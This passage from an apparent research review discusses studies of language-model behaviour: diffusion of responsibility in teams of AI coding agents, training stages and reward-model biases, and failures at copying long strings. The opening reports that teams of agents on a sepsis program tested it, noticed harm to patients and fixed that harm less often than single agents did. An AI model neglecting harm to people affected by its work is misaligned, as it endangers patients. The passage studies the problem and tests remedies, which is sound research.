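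Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts of the sepsis task and note whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview did each of these less often than a single agent, even though a team had nine agents that could have done them. Accounting for these behaviours reduced the difference between single agents and teams to 4 points.

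This is fairly good evidence for diffusion of responsibility in the sepsis task. However, the model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its judgements, even though it had to support them with quotations. Some coders may also have finished before there was a complete program to test, whereas Darley and Latané's students all heard the seizure. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

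If responsibility diffuses, putting one agent in charge should help more than telling every agent that it is responsible, and the results roughly match this prediction. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it, worked well for three of the five models. Neither telling every coder to take responsibility nor having agents review one another's work closed the gap. A group chat helped somewhat with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

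The most reliable remedy used both a safety lead and a document in which the manager set out what safety required before dividing the work. The document alone raised the sepsis score by 15 points but hardly changed how often agents tested the program or fixed problems. It probably made each coder more cautious, so the combination seems to work in two ways. In the news task, the combination brought most models to within a few points of a single agent's score, though Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind. All the models were Anthropic's, so other companies' models may respond differently.

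### Several kinds of training and too many explanations

McCoy and colleagues (2023) considered only next-word prediction, although GPT-4 was later trained to follow instructions as well. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that different stages of training give a model different functions. Training on prediction favours probable text, while training on human ratings favours text with an appropriate meaning. Explaining a behaviour as an adaptation therefore requires specifying which stage produced it.

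Comparing a model before and after later training can help show which stage produced a behaviour. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) examined the gap between what the model OLMo-3 judges to be right and what it chooses when it acts. The gap appeared before and after later training, which suggests that it began with next-word prediction. But the researchers don't consider the comparison validated, partly because the result depended on the prompt format. The stages are also hard to separate because developers often use *reward models* to score a model's answers during later training, and these reward models have their own earlier training on text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces biases in their scores to that earlier training.

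Another danger is that people can invent a function for almost anything, an objection Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made to evolutionary biology in 1979. If GPT-4 had done better on rare ciphers, someone could have explained the result by saying that rare text causes larger errors in training, and so larger corrections.

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) reports that models were no more accurate about the effects of policies when the relevant study had more citations. They were right only 39% of the time about a famous study of day-care centres, in which fining parents for arriving late made more of them late. This seems to count against the idea that models do better on common material. A defender of that idea could reply that the belief that fines deter people appears in text far more often than the study does. The reply may be correct, but it would be more convincing if the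 defender had said beforehand that the frequency of the belief mattered, rather than that of the study.

The best protection is to predict errors that nobody has yet looked for. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, starting from the architecture, the third of Anderson's factors. They suspected that a model copies a long string by finding where the last few tokens appeared earlier and continuing from there, instead of keeping track of its position. If so, repeated passages should make it lose its place.

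GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all failed to copy many strings well within their length limits, and did worse on more repetitive strings. Extra training on copying didn't fix the problem in another model, Qwen3-8B. Researchers then changed how small models represent position, giving each token a row and a column so that the original and the copy line up. With this change, single-layer models copied perfectly at up to 1,000 times the length they had trained on. The statistics of text might explain some of the original errors, since an exception in a regular pattern is improbable, but would not have led researchers to this fix.
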